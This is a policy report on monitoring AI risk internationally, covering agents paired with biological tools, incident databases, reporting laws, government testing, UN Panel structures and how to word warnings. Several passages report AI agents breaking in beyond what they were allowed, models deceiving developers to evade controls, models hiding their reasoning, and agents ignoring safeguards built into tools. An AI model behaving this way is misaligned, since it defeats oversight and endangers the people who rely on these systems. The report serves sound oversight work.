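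Users of biological tools normally need to know which tool suits the problem, how to prepare the data and what the results mean. An agent can do some of this for them. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND assessment of June 2026, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, as evidence that agents can already do the early parts of choosing and running several such tools. Managing a long project from the first idea to the laboratory is harder, and the Forum suggests agents may do this in the near future.

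Agents that write software could also help people build or change a tool. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI raised this possibility in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (April 2026). For example, somebody could use an agent to restore part of an ability that a tool's developers deliberately left out. A safeguard that depends on few people having the skill to undo it gets weaker as agents gain that skill.

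In other cases the agent may hardly need the tool. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to use public information to reproduce part of what a restricted tool does. If this happens, restricting access to the tool will protect people less than its developers expect.

This possibility is a problem for any body that tracks the two kinds of system separately. A list of specialised tools, such as the one behind the Global Risk Index, would not include a general-purpose model, even one that could do some of the same work. A team that monitors chatbots might also overlook the ability if it tests only whether a model answers dangerous questions.

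### More people, or worse harm

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways these combinations could add to the danger. They could lower the barriers, so that more people can do what experts already can, or raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do something worse than was possible before. The table uses invented numbers to show how each would affect expected deaths if one capable person in a million made an attempt each year and 1% of attempts succeeded.

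| Change | People able to make an attempt | Deaths if one succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Lower barriers | 300,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Higher ceiling | 30,000 | 100,000 | 30 |
| Both | 300,000 | 100,000 | 300 |

Lower barriers and a higher ceiling have the same effect on the total in this example, and their effects multiply when both happen, but they call for different responses. Safeguards on popular chatbots and checks on everyone who orders DNA help if the main problem is that more people can make an attempt. If the main problem is a higher ceiling, restricting access to particular tools and datasets makes more sense, because the concern is a few experts who may not need a chatbot's advice.

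The third and fourth rows are more speculative, since no public evidence shows that an agent with biological tools has made a worse weapon possible. The second row probably overstates the risk from newcomers, who would succeed less often than trained people. Physical bottlenecks limit both groups.

### Why testing each part alone is not enough

Developers usually test a general-purpose model on its own, and reviewers usually assess a biological tool on its own. Suppose an agent without the tool completes a harmless practice task 1% of the time, because it can't do the specialised calculation, and a novice with the tool completes it 2% of the time, because the novice can't operate the tool properly. An agent with the tool might succeed 40% of the time, because the agent can operate the tool and the tool can do the calculation. The two separate results would look reassuring, and neither would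 indicate this higher success rate.

Safeguards have the same problem. A tool's developers may have assumed that only trained scientists could use it. An agent's developers may look for dangerous requests in conversations, while the warning signs are scattered across the programs the agent runs, the data it opens and the tools it calls. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments from July 2026 which suggest that safeguards inside individual tools will not be enough, because agents may not comply with them. The Forum recommends coordinating safeguards across the model, the tool and the systems that connect them, with extra authorisation and human review for the riskiest work. The Forum's members sell agents, so their warning about agents deserves some weight, though they also have an interest in sharing responsibility with toolmakers.

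Nobody can test every combination. Pairing 50 agents with the 1,107 tools counted in the Global Risk Index would give 55,350 combinations, before counting any that use two tools. A monitor could begin with the five most capable agents and the 13 tools rated red in the Index, which makes 65 pairs. Testing each of those agents with every pair of red tools would add 390 combinations, so testers would soon have to choose again which ones to test. They would also need to repeat the work when a much better agent came out, because it may make an unchanged tool easier to misuse.

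The tests should use harmless tasks and compare people who have neither system, only the agent, only the tool, or both. If the gain from having both is much larger than the two separate gains combined, the combination creates a danger of its own. Including both novices and trained scientists would help show whether the combination mainly lowers barriers for novices or also lets experts do more.

### Whether institutions will set the pace

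Some researchers doubt that fast progress in AI will change the world equally fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But a hospital, for example, has to buy a system, train its staff and change its routines before the system has much effect. AI also does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

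This argument is strong for harms that depend on adoption. An agent can't disrupt a power grid through its normal work unless a power company has given it access, and the company may take years to decide whether to do that. Someone who looked only at test scores would probably expect the damage too soon.

The argument works less well for misuse. A criminal group does not need a procurement process or a training budget, and it can accept a tool that fails half the time, which defenders usually can't. Bengio and colleagues point out that the lack of agreed quality standards for AI security tools makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors, while attackers have no such constraint. Slow institutions could therefore delay the benefits of AI and some of its accidents while leaving people more exposed to attacks.

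Kapoor and colleagues draw a similar practical lesson, calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A monitor would therefore need to measure the defenders as well as the models: how many weeks hospitals take to install an urgent security update, how long a water company can run its pumps by hand, and how many DNA suppliers check their orders. If a new model cuts the time an attacker needs from a month to a day, a hospital that still takes three weeks to update, as it did before, goes from reasonably safe to exposed.

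## Where the evidence would come from

Organizations rarely publish the figures an international monitor would need, such as how often an AI developer's models hurt people or how long a hospital takes to install an update. The monitor would have to assemble its evidence from news reports, legal filings, tests and company documents, most of them produced for other purposes.

### Databases built from the news

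The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is probably the largest database of AI incidents. It held about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 on December 3, so it was growing by roughly 33 entries a day.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that is almost entirely automated. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. New entries appear quickly, one to four days after the event. But the OECD does not check whether the articles are true, and it accepts that they probably cover only some of the world's incidents.

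The database's "hazard" category is also very loose. On December 3, the database had nine entries dated December 2. Three were incidents: a lawsuit over a copied product database, a settlement over pirated books, and a cyberattack on an internet provider. The other six were hazards, and five of those were only warnings, such as Elon Musk's about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's about deepfakes. Musk's warning, made in interviews, added to the count of hazards although it did not make extinction more likely.

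The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors and public submissions. Its highest entry number in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Since the start of August, the database had grown by about two entries a day, a small fraction of the OECD's rate, although both databases draw mostly on the same worldwide news coverage.

The delay before an incident enters the database varies widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added from May to July 2026. One concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Another concerns Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated a huge earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. That large-scale failure of a narrow AI system took more than three years to reach the database.

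At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo is therefore probably no more dangerous than its neighbours, and a similar search in Albania or Bolivia might have found as many incidents.

Narrow systems appear in the database mostly when they fail in public. The 148 entries include 18 about robots, vehicles and other physical systems, eight about public institutions, and five about jobs and prices, together about a fifth of the total. According to TIME, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023. Anyone can see a fake video of a politician, but a person whom a model wrongly refuses a loan may never learn that a model was involved.

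### Why the counts do not measure risk

The number of entries about a system depends on at least four things:

entries = number of users × harm per user × share of harms that reach the press × entries per reported harm

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms 100 of them in a year, or one in a million. Journalists report 10% of the cases, which adds 10 entries to the database. The next year, the chatbot has 300 million users and its developer has halved the rate of harm, so it harms 150 people. Journalists are now more interested and report 40% of the cases, or 60. Follow-up stories bring the average to 1.5 entries per case, so the database gains 90 entries. That is nine times as many as the year before, although the number of people harmed rose by only half and each user's risk fell by half.

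Duplicates are a known problem because the OECD adds articles to an existing entry for only four days. It warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The database dated the settlement over pirated books December 2, but the settlement had received final approval in July, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). It seems to have come up again because of one Croatian author.

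Nobody has a good figure for total use either. The OECD tries to correct for growing interest in AI by showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and this share has fallen. But more news about product launches would also lower the share, even if the number of injuries stayed the same. To estimate risk, an analyst would need a measure of use, such as the number of patients a model has assessed or miles a car has driven.

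The press also doesn't report most near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. The paper also gives an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A pharmacist who catches an overdose that the prescription checker missed has learned something important, but newspapers won't hear about it.

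The counts are still useful. One documented case is enough to prove that a pathway exists, and a sudden cluster is a good reason to investigate. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes how coverage of each rises, comes and goes, or declines. A monitor could use this to find subjects that journalists have stopped covering, which may need closer attention.

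Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of the total number of cases, including those missing from both. Suppose newspapers report 60 injuries from a system, hospitals separately record 50, and 10 people are on both lists. The newspapers found 10 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or a fifth. If they found a fifth of all cases, the true total is about 300 (60 × 50 ÷ 10). Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate is too low when dramatic cases are more likely to be on both lists, which is probably common with AI. The method also works only if an analyst can tell that two reports describe the same case.

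### A common form for reports

A shared format for incident reports would help. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a form with 29 fields for the OECD. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm.

The form suits narrow systems quite well. The person filling it in can choose a task such as forecasting, recommending or recognising objects, and say whether the system is in a pilot project or in use across several countries. It also has a field for incidents in which several AI systems interacted.

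The optional fields include the system's name and version, the developer's name, the country, the date and the number of people harmed. If six hundred hospitals filled in only the compulsory fields, an analyst might have six hundred descriptions of overdoses and nothing connecting them to one supplier. A patient may not know which software a hospital uses, so making the system's name compulsory for everyone would discourage useful reports. It would be better to require it only from hospitals, companies and other organisations that can look it up. Perset and colleagues' framework lets national authorities make more fields compulsory, so countries could agree on this without changing the framework.

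The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The rulings could be especially valuable evidence about welfare and hiring software, because a court can make a ministry or an employer explain how it used a model.

### Reports that the law requires

News databases depend on somebody talking to a journalist. A legal duty can reach incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

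| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Narrow systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 if critical infrastructure fails or a breach is widespread | National authorities | Yes |
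| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |

These duties are much narrower than they may appear in the table. California's law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, and three of them involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into a company without hurting anyone, that might not count. The state will publish only anonymous totals, once a year from 2027.

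The European duty is the only one in the table that covers narrow systems, but for medical devices the AI Act requires manufacturers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU law on medical devices already requires them to report injuries. The manufacturer of the prescription checker would therefore probably report the overdoses it caused to medical device authorities, and a monitor that read only AI Act reports would miss them.

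Reporting laws seem to work reasonably well in other fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes research on American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. AI companies may look for similar gaps, and their lawyers could easily argue that a vague phrase such as "materially increased" does not apply.

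Companies also can't report problems they haven't heard about. In a European survey, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency 10%. People harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to the company whose app they were using, which may not have built the model. China already requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to complain. An international monitor could ask companies in other countries for yearly complaint totals, although these would mix serious injuries with many trivial problems.

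### Tests by government institutes

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Government institutes try to find dangers earlier by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is the best known, and the United States has a similar body in its Commerce Department. In San Francisco in November 2024, several countries' institutes formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including tests of agents working in different languages.

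Such tests can provide evidence that nobody else has. For example, the British institute found two of the unauthorised actions by agents in 2026. But developers usually decide which version the institutes can test and for how long, and a result may be out of date once the developer changes the model. The tests are also getting harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the British institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

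These institutes concentrate on general-purpose models. Medical regulators and transport authorities test some narrow systems, but there is no comparable international programme for recommenders or welfare software. A network that already compares test methods could reasonably test a few narrow systems each year, starting with those that many countries buy from the same supplier.

### What developers publish about themselves

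Developers have the best information, including how many people use a model, what they ask it and what the developers' staff worry about. OpenAI and Anthropic published more detail about their agents' break-ins than any outsider could have gathered. But companies choose what to publish and when, and Anthropic's explanation changed within weeks.

The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* cites a review that found major developers published almost no information about their models' effects on people. Industry also produced 51 of the most notable models of 2023, while universities produced 15. A climate scientist can measure temperature without asking an oil company, but a scientist who wants to know how many teenagers discuss suicide with a chatbot usually has to ask its developer.

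Governments have tried to make voluntary reports easier to compare. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, which since February 2025 has let developers of advanced AI answer a standard set of questions about their safety practices. The OECD analysed submissions from 20 organisations. The answers are useful for comparing what companies promise to do, but they describe practices, so they can't show how many people a company's models have hurt.

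### Inventories and horizon scanning

An inventory lists existing systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone. The Global Risk Index does this for biological tools. The US Food and Drug Administration lists AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, the Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems.

For narrow AI, inventories may be the most useful source, because these systems seldom attract attention before they fail. But inventories usually omit how many organisations use each system, which is the most important fact for correlated failure. A list of authorised devices would include the prescription checker, but probably not the fact that six hundred hospitals depend on it. Agencies also fill in registers themselves, so a ministry that doesn't think of its fraud software as AI may leave it out. A monitor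 could find some omissions by comparing the registers with public contracts.

Horizon scanning means looking for early signs of future dangers. In a typical scan, experts propose developments that others may have missed and score them in rounds, much as in the Delphi method. For AI, the signs might be a new biological dataset, a large government order for recruitment software, or a sharp fall in the price of laboratory robots.

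Scans are cheap and can cover any type of system, but they depend heavily on who takes part. A group of only language-model researchers will probably not think of crop insurance. It is also easy to remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so the organisers should attach a probability and a date to each warning and check two years later how many came true.

| Source | Who supplies the information | Usual delay | Narrow systems |
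|---|---|---|---|
| News databases | Journalists, then software or editors | Days to years | Mainly visible failures, such as car crashes |
| Legal reports | Companies | Days for the authority, often a year or more for the public | Mainly in the EU |
| Institute tests | Government testers, usually with the developer's permission | Weeks before or after a release | Rarely |
| Developers' reports | Developers | Weeks to months | Rarely |
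| Inventories | Agencies and researchers | Months to years | Yes, but without the harm they cause |
| Horizon scans | Invited experts | None, since they look ahead | Only if the organisers invite the right experts |

### Four ways the United Nations could divide the work

The people who collect this evidence need not be the ones who interpret it. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025), by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, describes four arrangements that the United Nations has used for other risks.

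| Arrangement | Who collects | Who analyses | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Can miss local problems |
| UN assessment of each country | UN | UN | Monitoring of hunger and famine risk | Needs a lot of money and coordination |
| National self-assessment | Each country | Each country, then the UN combines the results | World Health Organization, for epidemics; International Atomic Energy Agency, for nuclear safety | Quality varies, and reports may be late or incomplete |
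| Shared data | UN | Each country | World Bank's climate data portal | Countries with few analysts may not use the data |

Fournier-Tombs expects the UN Panel to begin with a global assessment and suggests adding assessments of individual countries later. An outside observatory, such as the OECD's or UNESCO's, could do the country assessments for the Panel. This order seems right, but the comparison with the IPCC is imperfect because the researchers whose work the UN Panel would review often can't get the data they need. The IPCC also reviews published work rather than measuring the climate itself, but the thousands of scientists it relies on have had weather stations and satellites for decades.

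The best arrangement probably depends on the type of system. A global assessment suits biological tools, because researchers publish most of them and a small team can read the papers from anywhere. National self-assessment would work better for the prescription checker. If twenty health ministries each listed the AI systems their hospitals rely on, a clerk at the United Nations could notice that the same supplier appears on every list.

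Self-assessment works badly when the government runs the system. The Dutch and Australian governments defended their benefit schemes for years, and neither would likely have reported itself to the United Nations. For such systems, the UN or an observatory should collect court rulings, auditors' reports and complaints directly. Countries with few experts would also need outside help gathering evidence, as they do with food shortages. The hunger monitors use a five-step scale, and a country that crosses a set level can receive help. Crossing a set level on a similar scale for AI might trigger a visit from technical staff, though countries would first have to agree on what each step means.

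Shared data would help identify harms from chatbots and recommenders, where each country might have too few cases to notice a pattern. A health ministry could compare its own figures with those of other countries, but it would need figures that companies currently keep private.

Fournier-Tombs also stresses that results must be comparable from year to year. This is a reason to collect a few facts from every country from the start, such as which suppliers its hospitals and banks depend on, even if the first results are patchy.

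### Who can demand evidence

The United Nations describes the UN Panel's assessments as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel can also consult outside experts informally and prepare briefs on particular subjects, so it can ask a company for figures, but it can't compel anyone to provide them. It could examine the break-in at Hugging Face in detail only because OpenAI chose to publish an account. The Panel's members must declare their financial and professional interests, which is important because so many of the experts work for the companies concerned.

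The European Commission is in a much stronger position because, since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed break-ins by their agents.

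The Commission may not get all the evidence it wants. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could examine the models the public uses but not the unreleased ones responsible for most of the trouble at Hugging Face. These powers also cover only general-purpose models. And because the Commission has to protect trade secrets, it could not simply send its files to the UN Panel, but it could publish a summary for the Panel to use.

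The United States government may see a great deal of evidence but share very little of it. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Governments have good reasons to withhold the details of a dangerous capability, but they seem to have much less reason to withhold which risks they test for, how many models they have tested, or how a company can fail a test. Without those facts, another country can't tell whether an American test should reassure it.

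### What companies and states might agree to share

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of work on the AI Incident Database and concludes that the hoped-for exchange of data between companies and governments has not happened. Fear of being sued is probably the main reason companies share so little. A company that keeps a careful record of how its product hurt people creates evidence that victims' lawyers can use against it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand other lawsuits waited on the outcome.

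McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into instructions for engineers. This might well make products safer, but it would give the monitor no evidence, and a competitor could repeat the same mistake. Companies might be willing to release less sensitive figures, such as the number of complaints of each kind and how many led to a change in the product.

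Since 1975, American pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also describes a similar system that NASA runs for American railways. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined it, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

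AI companies may behave more like the railways. They compete fiercely, and few of their staff belong to unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. So a monitor should offer them something in return, such as contributor-only access to detailed statistics on other companies' near misses. Careful companies have another reason to take part. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

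Confidentiality can harm victims by keeping evidence out of court. If a company could protect any document from the courts by sending it to the United Nations, it would send its most damaging ones. The agreement should therefore protect only the report itself and let courts demand the underlying records. It should also exclude deaths and serious injuries, which should be reported through the compulsory systems.

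States might find it easiest to begin with security incidents, as McGregor recommends. Governments have exchanged information about software flaws for decades, and most companies accept that this helps them. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and create a path to federal reporting, initially voluntary. But a monitor that received only security reports would learn very little about chatbot users or benefit claimants. The monitor would also need to collect complaints, court cases and health records on those people from the beginning, even if the figures were much rougher.

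To keep lists of shared suppliers away from attackers, states could give the monitor each supplier's name and the number of organisations that use it, without naming the organisations. The monitor could then discover, for example, that six hundred hospitals in twenty countries share a model, and each country could keep its own list of which hospitals to call.

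## How to inform governments, companies and the public

If a monitoring body discovers that six hundred hospitals share one prescription checker, it must then tell the people who can act on it. A health minister, the supplier's engineers and a hospital pharmacist need different information at different times.

### Who needs to know what

A warning is useful if it helps somebody make a decision that they would otherwise make badly or too late.

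| Recipient | Decision that a warning should help with |
|---|---|
| Ministers | Whether to pay for safeguards or propose a law |
| Regulators | Which suppliers to inspect, and whether to restrict a product |
| AI institutes | Which models and abilities to test next |
| Developers | Whether to fix, delay or withdraw a system |
| Hospitals | Whether to keep using a system today or check its work by hand |
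| Banks | Whether to stop an automated process or switch suppliers |
| Power grid operators | Whether to disconnect an AI system from the controls |
| States without technical capacity | Whether to buy a system, and whom to ask for help |
| The public | Whether to rely on a system for something important, and where to report harm |

Operators need the shortest message, such as an instruction to pharmacists to "check every dose of this drug by hand until further notice". A minister deciding whether to make staged software updates compulsory needs a detailed report on the machine learning involved, perhaps forty pages long, or at least an adviser who has read it.

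Many governments have no such adviser. According to the United Nations report of July 2026, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

The UN Panel's work is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for scientists from rival countries to sign the same document. A monitor could stay neutral and still list the available measures, with the cost and likely effect of each.

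A bad translation can make a warning dangerous. The United Nations report gives an example in which machine translation into Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Someone who speaks the target language should check every translated alert about medical software before it goes out.

### Four channels

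| Channel | Usual delay | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment | Months, sometimes over a year | Laws, budgets and research priorities |
| Shorter update | Weeks to months | A new ability or a major incident |
| Urgent alert | Hours to days | Steps that many organisations should take now |
| Private notice | Hours | A flaw that only a few people can fix |

A yearly assessment can weigh all the evidence together, and officials know when to expect it. The UN Panel completed its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

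Both international assessments also have shorter updates. The Safety Report's team published two Key Updates in late 2025, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards, because publishing a full edition once a year was too slow. The UN Panel's first thematic brief, released on September 21, 2026, covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier.

The Panel could publish that quickly partly because its findings don't need the UN's approval (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summaries line by line, which takes days of negotiation but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later.

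Two months was probably about right for a brief. OpenAI published its account in late August, and Anthropic revised its explanation of similar incidents in September, so a brief written in the first week would have been based on little information. But companies running similar agents needed to know in July that their test environments might leak, and only an alert could have reached them in time.

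A recent case shows how private notice and an urgent alert can work together. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that leading AI companies had privately warned the government beforehand. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so waiting can do damage even if nobody can read the data yet.

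The alert gave people a definite task, and they already had published standards to follow. But according to Radar Digital's *NSA warns of AI threat to current cryptography* (2026), officials kept the discoveries confidential while playing down any immediate, widespread risk. Readers had to guess how worried to be, and rumours spread. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) went further than the article, which noted that no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack the public-key encryption now in use. When a monitor has to withhold details, it should at least state how sure it is, how soon harm could come and when it will publish more.

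A supplier that is told privately about a flaw may do nothing. Security researchers often give a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish it whether or not it has been fixed. Ninety days would be far too long for a prescription checker that is missing overdoses. In that case the monitor should call the supplier and the health ministries within the same hour, because hospitals can protect patients by checking doses by hand. Telling only the supplier makes sense when nobody else can do anything useful and the flaw isn't yet hurting anyone.

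An AI monitor would also need contacts it can reach at any hour. Under the International Health Regulations, each country keeps such a contact point for the World Health Organization (WHO). Test calls every few months would reveal which numbers no longer work.

### From the UN Panel to governments

The Panel's main route to governments is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the General Assembly created at the same time as the Panel. The Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. On June 19, the Assembly held an informal briefing on the Panel, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

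The United Nations sent the Panel's report to every government and released it to the public on July 1, 2026, as Secretary-General António Guterres announced at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Ministers had five days to get advice on the report before discussing it, which is too short for most ministries. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel one hour to present the report.

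Attendance was high, although the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published on September 8. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

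- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

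None of this commits a government to do anything about a particular system. Safety was the first of four priorities Guterres named at the opening (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026), but the four areas hardly cover it, apart from protecting children. EJIL: Talk! found that countries said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The statements' common theme was access to AI.

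The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. A country with little computing power can reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about the dangers of a model it doesn't have.

The next Dialogue is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

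A finding from the July 2026 report would take 14 months to reach the September 2027 review. That is acceptable for deciding whether to fund testing institutes in Africa, but far too slow for responding to a faulty update. The Dialogue would be a good place to agree on what must exist before an emergency, such as contact points, common alert levels and rules about who may see restricted evidence.

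### The evidence dilemma

A government that waits for strong evidence of a danger may lose the chance to prevent it, while one that acts early may be acting on a mistake. The UN Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". How bad it is depends on what the government is thinking of doing. As a simple rule, a measure is worth taking when

p > C ÷ L

where p is the probability of the harm without the measure, C is what the measure costs and L is the loss it would prevent if the harm were otherwise going to happen.

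Suppose trying updates at ten hospitals first would cost €2 million a year and prevent €50 million of harm from a faulty update. The trial pays for itself if the chance of such an update is above 4% a year. A ministry whose experts put the chance somewhere between 5% and 20% doesn't need a better estimate to justify the trial. Banning the checker might cost €40 million, because the checker also catches many real overdoses. The ministry would need to think a faulty update at least 80% likely before a ban made sense.

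Guterres told governments at the July press conference, "Do not wait". That is good advice for cheap, reversible measures, but more doubtful for expensive ones. A warning should make clear which measures are already worth taking and what further evidence would justify the others.

Governments can also decide in advance how they will respond to a warning sign, as in the "if–then" strategy that the National Academies recommend for biological tools. For the hospitals, a ministry could agree with the supplier that two reports of missed overdoses within a day will automatically suspend an update. Officials would then be able to act in an emergency without first debating what to do.

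### How to word uncertainty

The UN Panel's July report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The sentence gives no date or number of victims, and "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 90%.

The IPCC uses two scales to avoid this problem. One is for confidence, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The other is for likelihood:

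| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. Anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an expert who gives a 50% chance that a new kind of cyberattack will succeed might have very little confidence in that figure.

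Here is an invented finding in the vague style:

> AI prescription software could pose serious risks to patients if hospitals do not manage it properly.

And here is a calibrated version:

> One prescription checker serves 600 hospitals in 20 countries. A faulty update is unlikely (about 10%, range 5–20%) to stop the checker's overdose alerts in most of these hospitals during 2027. Confidence is medium because the supplier has had two near misses but does not share its test results. Such a failure would kill or seriously injure about 100 people (range 30–300; low confidence). Trying each update at ten hospitals first would prevent most of these injuries (high confidence).

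A monitor can check the second version against events, whereas nobody could show that the first was wrong. If the monitor gives fifty separate events a 10% chance each, about five should happen. If twenty happen, its analysts are too optimistic and should raise their estimates.

Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in 24 countries and found that they generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the climate scientists meant. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. People may also stop reading when they see "unlikely", even though a 10% chance of a hundred casualties is worth a cheap precaution. An alert to hospitals should therefore start with what to do and then give the probability.

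Qualifications also tend to disappear between a report and the news. The Panel wrote that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks if the current rate of improvement continued. UN News' *'The science is here'* repeated the forecast without the condition. The press release for the September brief said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and only later said that the brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control. Journalists with little space will quote the first statement. A monitor should write its own one-sentence summary of each major finding, including the probability, before others publish summaries that omit it.

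### How soon a yearly report falls behind

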